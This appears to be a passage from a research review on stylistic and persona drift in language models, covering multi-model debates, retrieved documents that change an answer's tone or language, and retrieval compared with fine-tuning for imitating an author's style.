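In the 23-model comparison, every model continued a session that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Some of the drift in other developers' models may therefore be imitation of Claude's voice, and documents added by retrieval could have a similar influence. Ko and Geiping studied this transfer directly by having models debate for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms. A model's opponent was either a copy of itself or a different model.

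Copies of the same model ended up in a region of the embedding space characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. They measured how far a partner pulled a model away from its usual endpoint:

pull = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

Here s_A and s_B are the endpoints of models A and B when each talks to a copy of itself, and m is A's endpoint when it talks to B. A pull of 0 means A did not move towards B's endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it moved the whole distance in that direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, from the same developer.

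These numbers probably overstate how much style transfers. Two models in the same debate end up discussing the same point, while the endpoints used for comparison come from separate debates, so some of the measured shift may come from shared content.

The evidence is clearer for particular habits. When paired with Claude Haiku, models began to comment on the conversation itself, use bold type and mention being an AI more often than they did with copies of themselves. Models paired with Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. In one debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite stopped arguing and exchanged compliments in almost the same words, which is close to a repetition loop.

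The entropy of the models' vocabulary fell steadily over the 20 turns. Consecutive turns also shared more wording. This overlap levelled off at 0.67–0.85 for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell, so the models were reusing words more than ideas. They also hedged less, and their tone became more positive and agreeable, even though they had been instructed to take opposite sides.

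Some of this copying may come from the way software presents the conversation to the model. Luo and Laban recorded who wrote each message and, before every turn, relabelled the history to show which messages came from the model about to write and which came from its partner. Compared with an ordinary transcript, this reduced drift from an assigned persona in all three models they tested, and human reviewers found no remaining cases of one model mirroring the other.

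### Whether drift keeps growing

The studies show that a shift can appear early. Llama 2 70B drifted within eight rounds, and some models in the coding sessions drifted within 25 messages. The results differ on whether the shift keeps growing. Ding and colleagues found no growth over thousands of messages, and the average gap was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. They usually gave the model a fixed length of context, which could hide growth, but they also found almost no change from start to finish (+0.01) when they repeated the test with the full context. In the debates, vocabulary was still narrowing at turn 20, and the models were still moving away from the original topic.

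The difference may come from what enters the conversation. In a debate between models, each receives only the other's output, so one compliment can prompt another. In a coding session, the user, the files and the error messages keep supplying new text. Twenty turns may also be too few to reach a stable level.

The coding results do not refute the attention account. Ding and colleagues calculate the drift gap by subtracting the score after filler of the same length, which cancels out any drift caused by length alone. For Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was 0.20 when they compared real sessions with meaningless filler and 0.68 when they used an empty context instead. Much of the shift from a fresh chat therefore seems to occur even when the preceding text is meaningless.

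## What retrieved text does to style

Retrieval adds text to the model's context, and the model may pick up that text's style along with its content. If a museum's chat system fetches an engineering report for its facts, the report's stiff language might carry over into an answer meant for children. The system might also fetch old guides that the museum likes, specifically to show the model the right voice.

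### Documents fetched for their facts

Kang and McCosker argue that the retrieved documents largely determine an answer's tone before the model starts writing. They say the documents' style is "locked in" when the software assembles the prompt, so an instruction such as "use plain language" has little effect. Besides the clinical term "HIV patient", they describe a tutoring system that explains a subject to a beginner in the language of an advanced textbook, and a mental health service that answers a distressed user in the flat tone of a clinical guideline. Standard measures of faithfulness and relevance would miss all of these problems.

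The paper supports this only with examples and earlier research, and its claim about order is doubtful. A model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first token, so a tone instruction can affect the answer whether it comes before or after the documents. A weaker version of the argument is plausible, since a guideline may run to thousands of tokens and contain many phrases to copy, while the tone instruction may be only twenty tokens long. Training for faithfulness could make this worse. When Pham and colleagues trained a model with an ordinary faithfulness reward, it copied far more, and copied sentences keep their source's register.

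Kang and McCosker propose a system that would act before the model writes, ranking passages by terminology and reading level as well as subject, marking unsuitable terms and suggesting replacements. It would then check the finished answer and, if it was too hard to read, simplify it up to three times. They acknowledge that simplifying a clinical explanation can remove important detail, and that softening a warning can make it seem less urgent. They outline how to evaluate the system but report no results.

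### Answers in the wrong language

Language is easier to measure than tone, and translation can change a passage's language while keeping its facts. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and prepared them and their passages in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, answered the questions with passages in different languages. The prompt included an instruction to answer in the question's language and four examples in that language.

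With Chinese questions and Chinese passages from HotpotQA, 92.0% of Llama's answers were in Chinese. This fell to 68.4% with English passages, 77.7% with Arabic passages and 79.5% with Russian passages. Only the language of the passages changed, so it must have caused the difference.

However, most of the answers in the wrong language were in English, even when the passages were in Arabic or Russian, so the models were not simply imitating the passages. Foreign-language passages seem to make a model less likely to follow the language instruction, and it then falls back on English, which probably dominated its training data. Similarly, a clinical document might make an answer sound clinical, or it might make the model less likely to follow the tone instruction and so return to its default tone.

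The rates may overstate how often a model switched languages completely. Li and colleagues sorted the drifted answers by type and attributed roughly 55–74% of them to differences in how a name was written. Many HotpotQA answers are just a name, so some of these cases may be names left in Latin letters.

Larger models made the same mistake. In *XRAG*, Liu, Trenous and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions in German, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, each with eight English news articles. All five sometimes answered in English, Mistral Large most often and GPT-4o and Command-R+ least. In another test, with different questions and half the articles in the question's language, the models rarely answered in the wrong language. The comparison is not exact, but it suggests that some text in the question's language helps a model answer in that language. All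 these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

A search system can cause this problem by choosing the wrong version of a document. *MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 retrievers on collections that held the same passages in several languages. On one collection with 12 languages, the retriever best at finding the right content scored 94.9 out of 100 for ranking but chose the version in the user's language only 51.5% of the time. Another chose the user's language 99.9% of the time but scored only 69.9 for content. The two abilities were negatively correlated across the retrievers (−0.40), although one scored 94.6 for content and chose the user's language 84.1% of the time. Ordinary retrievers fail to account for register in much the same way.

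Li and colleagues also tested a remedy that adjusts the model's raw score u for each token, beginning after the first few tokens:

u′ = 1.1u for tokens in the requested language

u′ = 0.9u for tokens in other languages

Digits, punctuation and shared symbols keep their scores. (As written, the formula has the opposite effect on tokens with negative scores.) For Chinese questions with English passages, penalizing tokens from other languages raised the share of answers in Chinese from 68.4% to 90.6% and overlap with the reference answers from 0.182 to 0.306. Forbidding those tokens altogether lowered the overlap to 0.155 and cut the average reasoning from 104 tokens to 39.

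This remedy would be hard to adapt to tone. Software can often tell a token's language from its characters, but whether a word's tone is right depends on the setting. "Patient" may suit a hospital record but be wrong in a peer-support chat. Formality also depends on how words combine, so no list of forbidden tokens would capture it.

### Predicting what an author wrote

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) tested whether an author's other writing helps a model predict that author's words. The test used 50 authors who each had at least 50 stories in WritingPrompts, a public collection of short fiction. Deng set aside five stories per author, hid the last 100 characters of each, and measured the probability that the model Qwen3-4B assigned to the real ending.

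The model was given one of four things: none of the author's other stories, five retrieved chunks of them, the author's full history in the prompt, or extra weights trained on that history. The training method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, here a separate set for each author.

Deng reports the gains in nats per token. A nat is a unit on the natural logarithm scale, and for an ending of n tokens the gain is

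gain = (1/n) Σ ln(P_with / P_without)

where P_with and P_without are the probabilities of each correct token with and without the author's other writing. A gain of g nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by eᵍ. The perplexities below follow from Deng's averages.

| What the model had | Gain in nats per token | Rise in typical probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the author's other stories | 0 | 0% | 31.7 |
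| Five retrieved chunks | 0.060 | 6% | 29.8 |
| Full history in the prompt | 0.076 | 8% | 29.3 |
| Extra weights trained on the history | 0.473 | 60% | 19.7 |

Training produced almost eight times the improvement that retrieval did, and it beat retrieval for all 50 authors. Retrieving five chunks helped almost as much as supplying the full history, so a shortage of samples was probably not the main problem. This small model made little use of the writing samples in its prompt.

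Some of the gain from training may come from the extra weights learning how amateur fiction usually reads, which would help with any of these authors, rather than learning one author's personal style. Testing weights trained on a different author's stories would separate the two effects, but none of the four conditions did this.

Deng also acknowledges that the hidden endings were typically only about 22 tokens long and the authors share a strong genre style. The result did not carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, where training beat retrieval by only 0.003 nats per token, so the eightfold difference is a result for one small model and not a general ratio.

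Judges also disagreed about whether retrieval or trained weights produced better continuations. Excluding ties, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the trained model's version in 60% of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 in 68%, and Amazon's Nova Premier in 46%. In a blind test of 30 pairs, Deng preferred the trained model's version in 23 of the 29 that were not ties. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 15 of those 29 choices, about what chance would produce.

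Retrieval was much better at recognizing when a user had not provided a fact. In a separate test with fictional users, Deng asked about things the user had never mentioned. Both systems had similar instructions to say when a topic had not come up. The retrieval system answered correctly 99.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the trained weights. A system that has to imitate a user's voice without inventing facts about them might therefore need both retrieval and trained weights.

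### Retrieval against training in personalised writing

Earlier work on personalised writing was more favourable to retrieval. *LongLaMP* (2024), a benchmark of longer texts a user might write, reports that retrieving a user's past writing improved ROUGE-1 by 30.21% on average. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with the text the user actually wrote. A model can raise this score by picking up the user's favourite topics and names, so it is weak evidence about style.

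Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, compared retrieval with training, using Llama 3 8B, 200 users and four tasks from LongLaMP and an older benchmark, LaMP. They averaged GPT-5's scores for the outputs on five criteria, including consistency of style. They also tested their own method, GLASS, which uses neither retrieved samples in the prompt nor further training.

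| | GPT-5's score, range over tasks | ROUGE-1, LaMP-4 | ROUGE-1, LaMP-5 | ROUGE-1, LongLaMP-3 | ROUGE-1, LongLaMP-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal writing | 1.08–1.13 | 0.155 | 0.443 | 0.125 | 0.106 |
| Random samples | 1.16–1.27 | 0.118 | 0.162 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| Retrieved samples | 1.29–1.49 | 0.126 | 0.227 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| Weights trained for each user | 1.92–2.01 | 0.178 | 0.454 | 0.177 | 0.128 |
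| GLASS | 1.99–2.16 | 0.187 | 0.488 | 0.174 | 0.128 |

GPT-5, acting as the judge, rated text generated with retrieved samples of a person's writing slightly above text generated without any, and well below text from a model trained on that person's writing. Retrieved samples did better than random ones on every task, but GPT-5 also gave credit for personalised content, so the advantage may come from the samples' subjects rather than their style.

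Adding samples to the prompt reduced overlap with the user's real text on three of the four tasks, and retrieval cut it by almost half on LaMP-5. A drop that large is hard to explain by style. The model may have handled the longer prompt badly, for example by copying from the samples. Some of retrieval's disadvantage may therefore come from this small model's difficulty with examples, which current models might not have. The comparison is otherwise fairly neutral, since Chen and colleagues were promoting neither retrieval nor training.

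GLASS changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Software first runs the user's past texts through the model and computes vectors that represent the user's style. It then adds such a vector v to the model's internal representation h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the effect. GLASS adds one vector for the user's general habits and another for the type of request, because people may write differently in an email and on a forum. If the results replicate, they would show that past writing contains usable information about style that a small model fails to pick up from its prompt.

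### Notes refreshed during a conversation

Notes can describe a voice directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it from samples. The notes in *AI YOU Town* cover a persona's speaking style, values, identity, limits and recent commitments. Every ten turns, a model rewrites them using the current notes, the recent conversation and the persona's assigned traits. The model playing the persona then receives the new notes and the recent turns instead of the full conversation.

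The researchers compared this with a fixed persona description in 100-turn dialogues with eight fictional characters. A language model gave the refreshed version 4.38 out of 5 for style and the fixed version 3.47. They also had seven agents play Werewolf, a game of accusation and persuasion, for 100 turns and measured how far the agents strayed from their assigned personality traits. Refreshing the notes reduced the average deviation from 0.036 to 0.008 for GPT-4o mini, and by less for two other models. The deviation rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.013 to 0.015.

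These results are encouraging, but they don't show that refreshing the notes caused the improvement, because the fixed version kept the entire conversation in the prompt while the refreshed version kept only the recent part. Removing old text might have helped by itself. Researchers would need to test fixed notes with only the recent turns, and refreshed notes with the full conversation. They would also need to test unrelated text as a placebo, since even unrelated insertions made answers more like a standard assistant's in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions.

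Rewriting the notes is also risky because, if the persona has already become too chatty, a model that reads the recent conversation may record the chattiness as part of the persona's style. The assigned traits limit this, but a trait such as extraversion does not specify how formal a sentence should be. Notes can also affect more than style. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that stored facts about a user, such as age or occupation, changed the values that models expressed in their reasoning, even on questions where those facts were irrelevant.

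### A visible change can be a poor imitation

If documents can change the tone of an answer, it may seem odd that samples of an author's work barely help a model predict that author's words. But a change can be obvious to a reader and still have little effect on an average over all tokens. Suppose a clinical guideline raises the probability of "patient" from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the next 19 tokens alone. For text written in the guideline's style, the gain on "patient" is

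ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 nats

This averages about 0.07 nats per token over 20 tokens, close to the gain from retrieval in Deng's test. But a reader who objects to the word "patient" would notice it immediately.

Imitating a person is also harder than changing register. A few technical terms and longer sentences can make an answer sound clinical. To sound like a particular author, a model has to reproduce many small habits together, and a passage retrieved for its subject may show only some of them.

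The two findings are therefore compatible, but the evidence that tone leaks from retrieved text is weaker. Researchers have measured how poorly retrieval imitates individual writers in small models, whereas the claim about tone rests mainly on Kang and McCosker's argument and the experiments with language. General vocabulary statistics would not settle the matter, since a measure such as RETRO's almost unchanged self-BLEU is not evidence about formality.

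### An experiment with the same facts in different registers

A direct test would give the model the same facts in sources with different registers. The museum could prepare a formal and a chatty version of every page in its archive, with the same claims and about the same length. A language model could draft them. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) prompts a model to analyse a sample using the linguist Douglas Biber's dimensions of register, summarise its style in adjectives, and rewrite another text to match. People would then have to check that no fact had changed. *Out of Style* (2025) similarly rewrites users' questions in slang while keeping their meaning, but this experiment needs to vary the sources.

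The researchers would replay the same user messages for 100 turns, as Reani and colleagues did, and supply the same pages in one register or the other. They would repeat this with instructions to be formal, with instructions to be chatty, and with no style instruction. They would also run every version without documents. Human raters who could not see the sources would score the formality of the answers, and a separate check would make sure that the answers gave the same facts. At turn t, the leakage is

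Lₜ = Fₜ(formal sources) − Fₜ(chatty sources)

where Fₜ is the average formality score under a given instruction. Suppose the model is told to be formal and scores 80 out of 100 without documents, 82 with formal sources and 60 with chatty ones. The leakage is then 22 points. If it grows from turn to turn, the sources' influence is building up as more of their text enters the conversation.

If the scores with both kinds of sources instead move towards the model's level without a style instruction, the documents are weakening the instruction rather than passing on their own style. Foreign-language passages seem to partly have this effect. Varying whether the instruction comes before or after the documents would test whether its position matters, as Kang and McCosker's argument implies.

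The same runs could test whether suitable sources keep a style steady. If they do, formality should fall less over the 100 turns with formal sources than without documents. A higher score at the first turn would not be enough evidence, because formality could still fall just as fast afterwards.

To test how well a model imitates individual writers, the researchers could replace the two registers with samples from the target author and another author in the same genre. They could also compare weights trained on each author's work. Only the extent to which the target author's writing helped more than the other author's would count as personal style. The outputs would need to be much longer than 22 tokens, because some habits, such as how an author builds a paragraph, can't appear in a single sentence.
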